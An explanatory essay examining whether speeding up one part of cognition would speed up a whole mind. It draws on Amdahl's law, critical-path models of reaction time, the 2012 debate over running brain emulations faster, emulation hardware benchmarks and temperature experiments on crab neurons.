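# Whether speeding up one part of cognition would speed up a whole mind

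## What it means to speed up a mind, or part of one

Every mental act takes time because signals have to travel along nerves, cells have to respond to them, and each step can depend on earlier ones. Philosophers, neuroscientists and writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen if some or all of these processes ran faster. Biologists have warmed and cooled the nervous systems of animals, psychologists have tried to make people faster with nicotine and practice, and philosophers have imagined brains copied into faster machines. The common question is whether speeding up one part of a mind would make the whole mind proportionally faster or more intelligent.

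If a chess player's nerves carried signals twice as fast between eye and brain and between brain and hand, she would see her opponent's move and reach for her own piece a little sooner. But she spends most of each turn working out what to do, and that would take as long as before. Over a whole game she would save hardly any time, and her moves would be no better. If everything in her ran twice as fast, including deliberation, she would finish each turn in half the time. She would still play the same moves unless she used the extra time to look further ahead.

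People often treat three claims as one. The first is that a faster part makes the whole mind faster. The second is that a faster mind is more intelligent. The third is that the gain is proportional, so that doubling the speed of a part doubles the speed, or the intelligence, of the whole mind. A mind could gain speed from a faster part without gaining any intelligence, and it could gain a little of both without gaining either in proportion.

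A *partial speed-up* makes some processes in a system run faster while the others keep their old rates, as when only a chess player's nerves get faster. A *uniform speed-up* multiplies the rate of every process by the same factor, as when the player runs twice as fast throughout. If every step takes half as long, the whole process takes half as long, whether or not some steps overlap. Events inside the system keep their order and relative spacing, and only their timing relative to the outside world changes.

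Speeding up only part of a mind changes the relative timing of its parts, and some biologists argue that this alone would disrupt a brain. Even if it did not, there would be a limit to how much time a faster part could save, and there are two simple tools for working out that limit.

### Amdahl's law

The first tool comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view, common among engineers in the 1960s, that single computers had reached their limits and that further progress required joining many together. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping. These steps appeared to have to run one after another, so extra processors could not share them. Even allowing generously for reductions in housekeeping, he estimated that parallel processing could be at most five to seven times as fast as sequential processing.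 He concluded that effort spent on fast parallel processing was "wasted" unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

Amdahl wrote no equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, point this out and give the modern form of what engineers now call Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took up, s is the factor by which that part got faster, and S is the speed-up of the whole. If the original time is 1, the rest still takes 1 − p and the improved part now takes p/s, so S is 1 divided by (1 − p) + p/s.

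Suppose the steps that take up 60% of a task's time become ten times faster. The task then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if those steps took no time at all, the other 40% would remain, so the task could run at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster.

| Share of the task sped up | Part 2 times faster | Part 10 times faster | Part 100 times faster | Ceiling |
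|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |

The gain is proportional only in the bottom row, where every part speeds up equally. Even a very small part left at its original speed limits the overall gain once the rest is fast enough. Hill and Marty calculate that 1,024 processors finish a task only 91 times faster than one processor would if 99% of the work can be shared among them.

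Under the formula, slowing one part down can lengthen the whole task without limit. If a part takes a tenth of the task's time, making it ten times faster saves 9% of the total, while making it ten times slower almost doubles the total. So an experimenter who slows one part of a nervous system may see a large effect even if speeding up the same part would have almost none.

The formula also assumes that the task stays fixed. People with faster tools often take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the old ones early, as the chess player does when she uses her spare minutes to look further ahead. The formula treats the work as two parts done one after the other, but a brain does much of its work in parallel. A stage's share of the total activity is then a bad measure of how much it delays the whole.

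### The critical path

Suppose someone is shown a picture and played a sound at the same time, and has to press a button once they have recognised both. Recognising the picture takes 300 milliseconds (ms) and recognising the sound takes 200 ms, and both happen at the same time. Pressing the button takes another 100 ms. The total is 400 ms, because the press can't begin until the picture is recognised.

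Halving the time for the sound leaves the total at 400 ms. Halving the time for the picture, to 150 ms, reduces the total only to 300 ms, because the sound now takes longer than the picture. The person therefore gains only 100 ms from a picture stage that is 150 ms shorter. Making the picture stage even a thousand times faster would not reduce the total any further.

The *critical path* is the longest chain of stages that must follow one another, and its length sets the total time. In the example, it ran through the picture and the press at first, then through the sound and the press once the picture sped up. The *bottleneck* is the stage that limits the whole, and it can shift from one stage to another.

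Project planners use this method to draw up schedules. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) applies it to mental processes. In Schweickert's networks, a process can begin only when every process leading into it has finished, and reaction time is the length of the longest path from stimulus to response. A process off that path has *slack*, the amount of time it can run late without delaying the response. The sound stage above starts with 100 ms of slack. If a process with slack K takes x longer, the response comes x − K later, or is not delayed at all if x is smaller than K.

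Schweickert tested this on an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald. Participants heard the word "left" or "right" while an arrow pointing left or right appeared on a screen. They responded to one by speaking and to the other by moving a switch. In the harder version, they named the arrow's direction aloud and moved the switch as the word directed. When they knew both stimuli in advance, the spoken answer came after 216 ms. Leaving the word uncertain added 195 ms, and so did leaving the arrow uncertain. Leaving both uncertain added 363 ms, close to the sum, as expected if one decision had to wait for the other. In the easier version, participants repeated the word and pushed the switch the way the arrow pointed. Uncertainty about one stimulus or the other delayed the spoken answer by 106 and 68 ms, and uncertainty about both delayed it by 118 ms, not much more than the larger delay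 alone. This suggests that the two decisions happened at the same time, though Schweickert acknowledged that a more complicated arrangement could produce the same numbers.

Schweickert's theory deals with processes that get longer, but the data also show the effect of shortening one. Making the stimulus that participants answered by hand predictable, while the other stayed uncertain, brought the *spoken* answer forward by 168 ms in the harder version of the task and by 12 ms in the easier version. So there may be no general answer to how much a person would gain from quicker decisions. Schweickert writes that the order of mental processes itself "is not fixed but depends on the experimental task".

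His method assumes that each manipulation changes the length of one process and leaves the other processes, and the network, as they were. This assumption matters a good deal for brains. Outside the laboratory, changes are seldom so isolated. *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) studied a less isolated change, the new workstations that the telephone company NYNEX was considering for the operators who answered when callers dialled 0. The new machine needed fewer keystrokes for most calls and filled the screen 880 ms sooner. Adding up these savings gave a prediction that calls would take 18.6% less time. In a four-month trial covering more than 72,000 calls, operators on the new machine were 3.4% slower, or 0.65 seconds per call. A critical path model that Gray and colleagues had built without seeing the results predicted a loss of 0.63 seconds.

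Their models also show why. In one type of call, the redesign removed two keystrokes from the beginning, but this saved no time because the operator was still busy greeting the customer and listening. It put one of those keystrokes back at the end, when everything else had finished, so it made the call longer. The new machine filled the screen sooner but took longer to show the first line, which was all an operator needed to start speaking.

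In a pure critical path network, shortening a stage can never lengthen the total. The new workstation slowed calls because its designers had also moved keys and steps around, so the trial doesn't prove that speeding up the parts can slow the whole. It does show that adding up the time saved in each part, without considering how the parts fit together, can produce a badly wrong prediction. According to 1997 course notes from the University of Toronto, operators spent 64% of their time on conversation, 16% waiting for the system, and only 11% on the keying and reading that a better workstation could speed up. By Amdahl's law, a workstation that eliminated that 11% would have made calls about 1.12 times as fast.

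### Speed and intelligence

So far the gains have all been in time. Whether a faster mind is thereby a more intelligent one depends partly on what the word "intelligent" covers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examines the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design machines more intelligent still, and he begins by keeping the two notions apart. He assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent: a system that gets faster, "with no other relevant changes", has not thereby become more intelligent. Runaway growth in speed and runaway growth in intelligence are then separate possibilities, and either could happen without the other. Copies of human brains running on fast hardware might help to bring about greater-than-human intelligence sooner, but in his terms they would not be examples of it. (The proportionality thesis on which his main argument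 leans is a different claim, about intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems.)

Chalmers stipulates this without arguing for it. The best-known reason for accepting it is a thought experiment by the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, about a dog's mind sped up enormously. Presumably, even "a thousand years of doggy living" would not give the dog any human kind of insight. Vinge calls a human-level mind that only thinks faster "weakly" superhuman, and reserves "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in more than speed.

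Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a half-joking message to a mailing list, is more optimistic about sped-up dogs. A person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by following instructions step by step. If whatever a superintelligence does is a computation, then a person who was sped up enough and had the right instructions could do it too. Bostrom suggests that twenty poodles could as well, if someone trained them to carry out the basic steps, copied their brains into a very fast computer and settled disagreements by majority vote. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the answer depends on how one defines intelligence. The poodle example weakens Chalmers's distinction less than it seems to, because all the cleverness is in the instructions and speed only makes it practical to follow them.

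Ordinary usage is less strict. People use "quick" as a compliment to someone's mind and "slow" as an insult, and when asked what intelligent behaviour looks like, they mention learning rapidly and making judgments quickly. The Wechsler adult intelligence test includes *processing speed*, which is how quickly a person completes simple mental operations, as one of the five areas of its full scale, beside verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning and working memory (Pearson, 2025). But Pearson, the test's publisher, also provides a separate General Ability Index for people with working memory or processing speed difficulties, which suggests that even testers sometimes want to know how well a person thinks apart from how fast. Researchers use the term *general intelligence*, or *g*, for the common factor behind people's positively correlated scores on different mental tests,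 and quicker people tend to score somewhat higher. This correlation describes differences between people and doesn't show what would happen if one person got faster.

Time limits on tests account for much of the disagreement. If every part of a person's mind ran twice as fast, she should score on a half-hour test what she would previously have scored in an hour. Her score on an untimed test should not change. Someone who treats the timed score as a measure of intelligence will say that she has become more intelligent, while Chalmers will say that she has become faster, but they need not disagree about what she can do.

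A partial speed-up is harder to classify, because of Chalmers's proviso that there be no other relevant changes. Speeding up one process but not its neighbours also changes the relation between them. If a person took in new information faster while her memory of the previous item faded at its old rate, she might be able to compare more items at once, and so solve problems that she could not have solved before at any speed. The mismatch might equally well confuse her. Either result would change her ability, not just her pace. So although a partial speed-up saves less time than speeding up the whole mind, only the partial one leaves room for a change in intelligence in Chalmers's sense.

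### Substrate independence

Nobody knows how to make every process in a living human brain run twice as fast, so people who take a uniform speed-up seriously usually imagine a mind running on a different material. *Substrate independence* is the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, not on what they are made of. Chalmers defends a version of it in which a system that duplicated a person's internal computational structure, and not only their outward behaviour, would also duplicate the important inner aspects of the mind, including consciousness and understanding. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block disagree, arguing that even a complete emulation of a brain might have no mind. Vinge mentions a 1992 workshop whose participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates, but they were not a neutral sample, since they had come to discuss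 how to build a thinking machine.

If the view is right, human thought runs at its present pace because neurons do, and the same *functional organisation* (the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs) could run faster in something else. But the effect of a signal in the brain can depend on when it arrives. To copy the organisation at a higher speed, an engineer would have to preserve at least the relative timing of its signals.

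## The dispute over running a brain emulation faster

A *whole brain emulation* is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal workings in enough detail to behave as that brain does. In July 2012 the biologist PZ Myers and the readers of his blog argued about whether such a model could run faster than the brain it copied. Myers was answering another blogger, Chris Hallquist, who had discussed a proposal to preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices, scan them and build a simulation from the scans.

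One of the passages that Myers attacked comes from a book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They wrote that axons, the fibres that carry signals away from nerve cells, transmit at 75 metres per second or less. Human physiology fixes that speed, they argued, but software minds could move to faster hardware and so process information more rapidly. Myers quoted this straight after criticising the brain emulation plan in a different work, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, Muehlhauser had invited comments on the chapter, and a preprint was online by the end of March 2012. The passage was probably an easy target because it jumps from the speed of one component to the speed of a whole mind.

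### Why timing matters in a brain

Myers asked how anyone could make the computations faster without disrupting the interactions among the parts. He argued that a brain has no single speed to increase. Axons differ in how far a voltage spreads along them before it fades. Synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to the next, differ in what they release and how the receptors on the other side respond.

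Cells also use timing. Some respond to the *phase difference* between two inputs, meaning whether the peaks of one rhythmic signal line up with the peaks of another. Cells become less responsive after repeated firing, and some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two cells fired first. Myers thought that simply turning up the speed would disrupt all of this.

The biology is sound, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept much of it. They cite experiments in which the order of two spikes (brief electrical pulses from nerve cells) determined whether a connection strengthened or weakened, with a precision finer than 5 ms. They call the evidence that exact spike timing is essential incomplete, but to be safe they assume that an emulation needs a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms.

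A small made-up circuit shows what could go wrong. Two signals start together towards a cell that fires only if they arrive within 1 ms of each other. Path A is a single axon, which takes 6 ms. Path B is a 2 ms axon followed by a 4 ms synaptic relay.

| | Path A | Path B | Gap | The cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 6 ms | 2 + 4 = 6 ms | 0 ms | fires |
| Axons twice as fast | 3 ms | 1 + 4 = 5 ms | 2 ms | stays silent |
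| Everything twice as fast | 3 ms | 1 + 2 = 3 ms | 0 ms | fires |

With faster axons, both signals arrive sooner, but no longer at the same time. If the axons become s times faster, the gap between the arrivals is 4 − 4/s ms, so the cell falls silent and the circuit stops working once the axons are more than a third faster. Biologists have tested how much mismatch real circuits tolerate by warming crabs' nervous systems and cooling part of songbirds' brains.

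"Everything" in the bottom row has to include the receiving cell. When the cell's own processes run twice as fast, it fires only if two signals arrive within 0.5 ms of each other, instead of within 1 ms. Suppose two other signals normally arrive 1.6 ms apart, so the cell doesn't fire. When the circuit runs twice as fast, they arrive 0.8 ms apart. A cell that still had a 1 ms window would wrongly fire, but one that had sped up with the rest of the circuit would not.

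### Multiplying every rate

The same reasoning holds for a system of any size. Let x(t) stand for the complete state of a brain at time t, including every voltage, chemical concentration and synaptic strength. Let u(t) stand for everything that reaches the brain from outside. A rule f then gives the rate at which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u(t))

Now take a second system, y(t) = x(kt), which at time t has already reached the state that the original reaches at time kt. If k is 2, the second system goes through in one second what the first goes through in two. By the chain rule of calculus,

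dy/dt = k f(y, u(kt))

The k in front of f means that every internal process runs k times as fast. The u(kt) means that the inputs must also arrive k times as fast. If both conditions hold, the second system passes through the same states as the first, in the same order. Delays shrink by a factor of k, so a signal that took 6 ms to arrive takes 6/k ms. Random events, such as a synapse's occasional failure to pass on a signal, must happen k times as often.

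Unlike a living brain, a simulation can have all its rates multiplied at once. Many simulations advance in small steps of simulated time, often 0.1 ms, and at each step the computer calculates the next state from the current one. In the made-up circuit, path A takes 60 steps, while path B takes 20 for its axon and 40 for its relay. A computer that runs 10,000 of these steps a second simulates the circuit in real time, and one that runs 20,000 simulates it twice as fast. At the faster speed, path A still takes 60 steps and the model's axons, synapses and receptors are unchanged, but each step takes half as much real time.

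A commenter who signed as Andrew G. gave Myers essentially this answer. He wrote that the interactions among the parts belong to the simulation, so running it faster does not change them. He added that holding a simulation to real time is harder than letting it run as fast as the computer allows. Carl Shulman, another commenter, wrote that running the same programs on a faster computer gives the same results sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom had already defined a successful emulation as one that produces the same behaviour and results as the original, "possibly with a speed difference".

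Some ways of gaining speed are riskier, such as making each step cover more simulated time so that the computer has fewer steps to work out. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that steps must be short enough not to disrupt the timing of spikes. If each step covered 5 ms and the model recorded spike times no more finely than that, it could not represent the difference between a 0.5 ms gap and a 2 ms gap, and Myers's objection would apply after all.

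Dividing the work among more processors can also change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds the results. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences may grow until two runs of the same model diverge. They suggest requiring only that an emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, a fast run that diverged from a slow one because of rounding would still show behavior that the original brain might have produced.

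Marcus Ranum, also in the comments, raised a different objection. He wrote that a near-perfect simulation of a V-8 engine would blow up if run at 10,000 revolutions per minute, because the simulated oil could not keep the simulated bearings lubricated. Andrew G. replied that simulating an engine at 10,000 revolutions per minute is different from simulating one at 1,000 and running the simulation ten times faster. In the sped-up simulation, the oil still has as much simulated time as it needs. Another reader compared speeding up the simulation to playing a film at double speed. Ranum withdrew the objection.

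### A body and a world at the same speed

Myers maintained his objection. He answered that a brain constantly interacts with a body and its surroundings, so unless somebody also built a vastly sped-up model of the whole universe, the emulation would be running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank. In terms of the equation, he was asking where the input u(kt) would come from.

Suppose an emulation runs twice as fast as a brain but hears through an ordinary microphone. A note of 440 Hz then reaches it at 220 cycles per second of its own time, an octave too low, and every sentence seems to last twice as long. The signals inside the emulation keep their timing relative to one another, but sounds from outside no longer match that timing.

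Defenders of emulation answer that a computer can also simulate the body and its surroundings, and run them at the same speed as the brain. All three then form one larger system. Inputs that used to come from outside the brain become part of the state x, and the equation covers the whole system.

Giving an emulated person an environment doesn't require simulating a whole universe. Andrew G. thought that simulating ordinary mechanics would be enough, unless the person had a physics laboratory. Hallquist complained that Myers had missed the pages in which Sandberg and Bostrom discuss this. They distinguish an *adequate* environment, which gives a brain enough input to work with, from a *convincing* one, which a person could hardly tell from reality. They thought existing video game engines might already be adequate for testing.

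Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations per second, and a detailed body about a hundred trillion. They put the brain at a million trillion, even with simple model neurons, so the body and the world would add little to the total. These figures are for real time, and for a slower emulation they would slow the environment by the same factor and reduce the computing power in proportion. By the same rule, an emulation at ten times the speed needs ten times the computing power for both its world and its brain.

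Researchers already connect simulated nervous systems to simulated bodies on a small scale. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, which links a detailed model of the sensing and movement circuits of the tiny worm *C. elegans* to a simulated body and environment. The simulated worm's movements change what it senses, which affects how it moves next.

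A commenter called Cuttlefish pointed out that a person's surroundings include other people, who have working brains of their own. An emulation would therefore need other emulations running at its own speed for company. Shulman accepted that an emulation could not practically interact with the outside world in real time, but thought that fast and slow minds could still exchange text, audio and video files.

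*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides of another disagreement, about how much of the body an emulation needs. Hormones and other chemicals from the body constantly affect the brain, so a faithful copy of a person might require a model of that person's own body chemistry. But people can lose limbs, organs and even their eyes without losing their memories or becoming someone else. Whichever side is right, any hormones in the model can speed up along with the rest of it.

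### Parts that keep their own time

Ranum had a better example from the early 1980s, when he helped move an operating system from one computer to a faster one. An operating system may contain assumptions about time, such as that a disk drive will be ready after a certain number of clock ticks. If the clock speeds up but the disk does not, that number is wrong, and the system can miss a signal from one device and fail to wake another.

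Comparing the simulation to a film does not answer this objection, because the disk is outside the simulation. In a faster simulation of the whole computer, including the disk, the disk would still be ready after the right number of ticks. Ranum, however, describes a partial speed-up. The same timing problem would arise for a fast emulation that had to control a robot arm, watch through a camera or work with a piece of living brain. The designer would have to slow the emulation down, or add a buffer between it and the slower part to store signals and release them at the right moments.

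Yudkowsky himself has given a warning that sounds much like Myers's objection. He was criticising people who talk of making themselves a hundred times smarter as if they only had to scale something up. He wrote that every part of a brain depends on the parts around it working in a certain way, since those parts are the environment in which it evolved. Enlarging the frontal cortex would therefore push the rest of the brain outside the conditions to which evolution had fitted it.

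Changing only one part is a problem because the neighbouring parts then get signals that are too strong, too frequent or too early for them. In the made-up circuit, faster axons have this effect on the receiving cell. When every part speeds up by a factor of k, each one receives signals k times as fast and also handles them k times as fast, so nothing changes relative to its own pace. Someone can therefore accept Yudkowsky's warning and nearly all of Myers's biology and still think that a whole emulation could run faster.

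### Whether anyone could make an accurate copy

The reply to Myers assumes that there is an accurate emulation to speed up, but he denied that anyone could make one. He had prepared zebrafish brains for the electron microscope, and he knew that even these tiny pieces of tissue deteriorate in the fraction of a second that chemicals take to preserve them. Very rapid freezing works better, but he said it preserves tissue excellently only to a depth of 5 thousandths of a millimetre, and that damage from ice crystals appears by a depth of 20. He also knew of no way to record the chemical state of every part of every cell. Three years later, in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), he argued similarly that biologists can read the letters of a genome in order, but that this does not tell them how the letters give rise to a cell.

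He may have been right about this, but it is a separate question from speed. A model that leaves out something important will go wrong at any speed, only sooner when it runs faster. If it is accurate at the brain's own speed, it will be just as accurate at ten times that speed, provided its inputs speed up too. So emulation may be hopeless, but not because a faster clock would put the parts out of sync.

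Much of the dispute depends on how detailed an emulation has to be. Myers argued that anyone who copies a brain without understanding it needs to know about every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a model can leave out the details below some coarser level, as a programmer can imitate an old computer without simulating the currents in its circuits. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to their plan, most participants guessed that the right level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemicals inside cells. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

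Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, there had been meaningful progress towards whole brain emulation only in small animals. In 2012 Myers scoffed that nobody could model even a nematode worm. Models of one such worm, *C. elegans*, now reproduce some of its basic behaviour, and models of the entire fruit fly brain have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. These models still largely leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave.

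Emulation of mouse and human brains remains at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 of them. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell, so it is hard to test whether a model behaves like the real brain.

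### How fast the hardware could go

The figure of 75 metres per second is a poor guide to how fast an emulation would run. Signals travel much faster in a computer than in an axon, but simulating a second of brain activity can still take hours. In 2006 an IBM supercomputer needed 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 22 million fairly detailed neurons, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Most of the large simulations they surveyed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biological neurons.

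Comparisons of components are still common. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. It concludes that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it took a thousand transistor operations to match one spike. The page presents this as a comparison, not as an estimate of how many operations a spike would need. The comparison also leaves out the time a computer spends fetching data from memory and passing it between processors, which tends to slow large brain simulations.

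*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects measurements of how fast different computers run a 2014 model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. It compares the computers by their *real-time factor*, which is the time the computer takes divided by the time that passes in the model. A factor of 2 means that the simulation runs at half the speed of the real tissue.

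| Year | Computer | Real-time factor | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for simulating neurons | 20 | 20 times slower |
| 2018 | 12 linked computers with ordinary processors | 2.5 | 2.5 times slower |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, after improvements | 1 | same speed |
| 2021 | one graphics card | 0.7 | 1.4 times faster |
| 2022 | 345 linked programmable chips | 0.25 | 4 times faster |
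| 2023 | 35 linked programmable chips | 0.05 | 20 times faster |

A result counts only if the simulated spikes have the same statistics as those in a reference run. So the model circuit behaves much the same whether it runs twenty times slower than real time or twenty times faster, as the equation predicts. This is useful but limited evidence for the reply to Myers. The model represents a generic patch of cortex with very simple neurons, and matching statistics do not show that each spike occurs at the right time. Programmers can also pass the test with shortcuts that would be no use in a brain that has to learn, such as giving whole groups of synapses a single fixed strength.

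Communication is a large part of why further speedup is difficult. Senk and colleagues report that, with current software for ordinary processors, just passing messages between the linked computers takes longer than the fastest system in the table needs for the entire job.

Bigger brains make this worse because they do not fit on one chip. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics processor can calculate fast enough to run a fairly simple model of a mouse brain in real time. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and such a processor has at most 288 gigabytes. Just holding the model would take four to seven processors, which would have to keep sending spikes to one another.

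*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scale simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on 18,432 linked computers in Shenzhen. The network was based on brain scans, which do not show individual synapses. To save memory, the program regenerated synapses when it needed them instead of storing them all. Sandberg and Bostrom had judged an earlier simulation that used this method to be ill suited to emulation, which has to reproduce the synapses of a particular brain. The program did about 24 million billion calculations per second, about 1% of what the computers could do in theory.

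Part of the reason is that spikes make very small messages, averaging 357 bytes, and the links between the computers reach full capacity only with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by using the brain's own delays. If a spike is not due at its destination for another 75 steps, which is about the average in their model, the computer can send it early or hold it back and bundle it with others. This is slack in the same sense as in Schweickert's networks. It shrinks as the simulation speeds up, because 75 steps then take less real time but the links are no faster.

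Delays in the links between computers can also limit the simulation's speed, however fast the processors are. A message on the Shenzhen machine takes 1.07 millionths of a second to cross a single link. If some spikes had to reach another computer within 0.1 ms of simulated time, the simulation could run at most about 93 times as fast as real time. Engineers could raise this limit by placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip or by building faster links, but they could not remove it, because no signal can travel faster than light. Light takes 33 billionths of a second to travel ten metres, so processors that far apart would limit the same simulation to about 3,000 times real time.

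An emulation may become too expensive to speed up long before it reaches such a limit. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson uses "top cheap speed" for the highest speed at which the cost of running an emulation still rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Up to that point, doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware for half as long, so a day's worth of thinking costs about the same. Beyond it, each further gain costs more than the last. The 2006 IBM simulation showed a slight version of this. Its speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 it lost about 23% to overhead.

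This matters to people who hope to use fast emulations, such as the organiser of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue in which Sandberg took part. The organiser was interested in uploading researchers who work on AI safety and then "simply" running them faster. How much faster would depend heavily on how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain in real time would take 10^18 calculations per second with simple spiking neurons, 10^22 with a model of the voltages and currents in every branch of every neuron, and 10^43 with a model of every molecule. The whole Shenzhen machine has a theoretical peak of about 2.7 × 10^18. By those estimates, and ignoring memory and communication, it could run the simple model at nearly three times real speed, but would run the branch-level model about 3,700 times slower than real time.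 If Myers was right that every molecule matters, no computer that anyone knows how to build could run an emulation even in real time.

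## Warming a crab's nervous system

Heat speeds up nearly every process in a nerve cell, but by different factors, so warming living nerve tissue is a good test of Myers's worry that speeding up a brain would put its parts out of sync. Biologists have often done this with a small group of neurons that controls the stomach of the Jonah crab, *Cancer borealis*. The crab's body is the same temperature as the sea around it, and in summer the temperature of the shallows where it feeds can vary between 8°C and 24°C in a single day.

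### A rhythm in three phases

The *stomatogastric ganglion* is a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons. It keeps producing its rhythms after a biologist moves it, along with a few connected ganglia, from the crab to a dish of cool salt water. One of these rhythms, the *pyloric rhythm*, moves the part of the crab's stomach that filters food. It repeats about once a second at 11°C.

In each cycle, three kinds of neuron fire bursts of spikes in turn. The pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire first, then the single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then the pyloric (PY) neurons. The PD neurons belong to a three-cell pacemaker that oscillates by itself. While the pacemaker fires, it inhibits the LP and PY neurons. Once it stops, they rebound and fire, and LP does so sooner than PY. The PY neurons then silence LP, and the next pacemaker burst starts the cycle again.

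A neuron's *phase* is the time from the start of the PD burst to the start (or end) of its own burst, divided by the length of the cycle. At 11°C, LP starts about 40% of the way through the cycle, which is a delay of 400 ms if the cycle lasts 1,000 ms. If the cycle shrank to 250 ms, LP would have to start after 100 ms to keep the same phase. If the delay stayed at 400 ms, the pacemaker would begin another burst before LP had fired.

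Biologists describe the effect of heat on a process by its *Q10*, the factor by which its rate rises when the temperature rises by 10°C:

rate at T = rate at T₀ × Q10^((T − T₀)/10)

A Q10 of 1 means that temperature makes no difference. Because the formula is exponential, small differences in Q10 become large differences in speed as the temperature rises. Over 20°C, a process with a Q10 of 2 becomes four times as fast, while one with a Q10 of 3 becomes nine times as fast. If every process in a circuit had the same Q10, warming would speed them all up equally.

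### Four times as fast, with the same timing

Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, gradually warmed seven of these preparations from 7°C to 23°C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, a Q10 of 2.32. The phases at which bursts started and ended hardly changed. Their Q10s were between 0.94 and 1.04, and none differed significantly from 1. When the researchers stretched the warm recordings to the same cycle length as the cold ones, the voltage traces nearly matched.

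They then measured some of the processes inside the LP neuron. The two currents that matter most for its timing, *I_A* and *I_h*, each flow through their own kind of channel in the cell's membrane. The *conductance* of a set of channels is how readily they let current through. The right-hand column of the table follows from the Q10s.

| Quantity | Q10 | Factor of change from 7°C to 23°C |
|---|---|---|
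| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 | 3.8 |
| Phase at which LP starts firing | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Size of the voltage dip when other neurons inhibit LP | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| LP's conductance at rest | 1.56 | 2.0 |
| Inhibitory current into LP | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| I_A: conductance | 1.90 | 2.8 |
| I_A: rate of switching on | 3.00 | 5.8 |
| I_A: rate of switching off | 3.78 | 8.4 |
| I_h: conductance | 3.13 | 6.2 |
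| I_h: rate of switching on | 3.36 | 7.0 |

Several processes together produce the voltage dip, and all of them changed, even though the dip's Q10 is close to 1. The conductances, currents and switching rates grew by factors of between 2 and 8. In the made-up circuit of axons and relays, the receiving cell stopped firing once the axons were more than a third faster than everything else. In the crab, the growth factors within a single cell differed about fourfold, and the cell still fired at the right point in the cycle. So parts that depend on one another's timing don't always have to speed up by exactly the same factor.

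### How the timing holds

Tang and colleagues explain the steady phase by a balance between the two currents. I_h is an inward current that switches on when other neurons inhibit the cell, and it pushes the cell to fire sooner. I_A is an outward current that delays firing. Warming makes both currents larger and faster. It also strengthens the inhibition from the pacemaker, which switches on more I_h and makes more I_A available. Because the two opposing effects grow together, LP's delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the length of the cycle.

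They tested this idea on 1,304 computer models of the LP neuron, feeding each one an inhibitory signal that sped up with temperature as the real rhythm does. If nothing inside the model neuron sped up, LP usually fired later and later in the cycle. Giving I_A and I_h their measured Q10s reduced this drift. They also gave all of the neuron's currents the same Q10. With a Q10 of 1.5, LP still fell behind as the temperature rose. With a Q10 of 2 it roughly kept its place, and with a Q10 of 3 it fired too early. They suggest that LP would keep its place best if every current that affects phase had a Q10 near that of the rhythm, about 2.3, as one would expect from the time-scaling argument.

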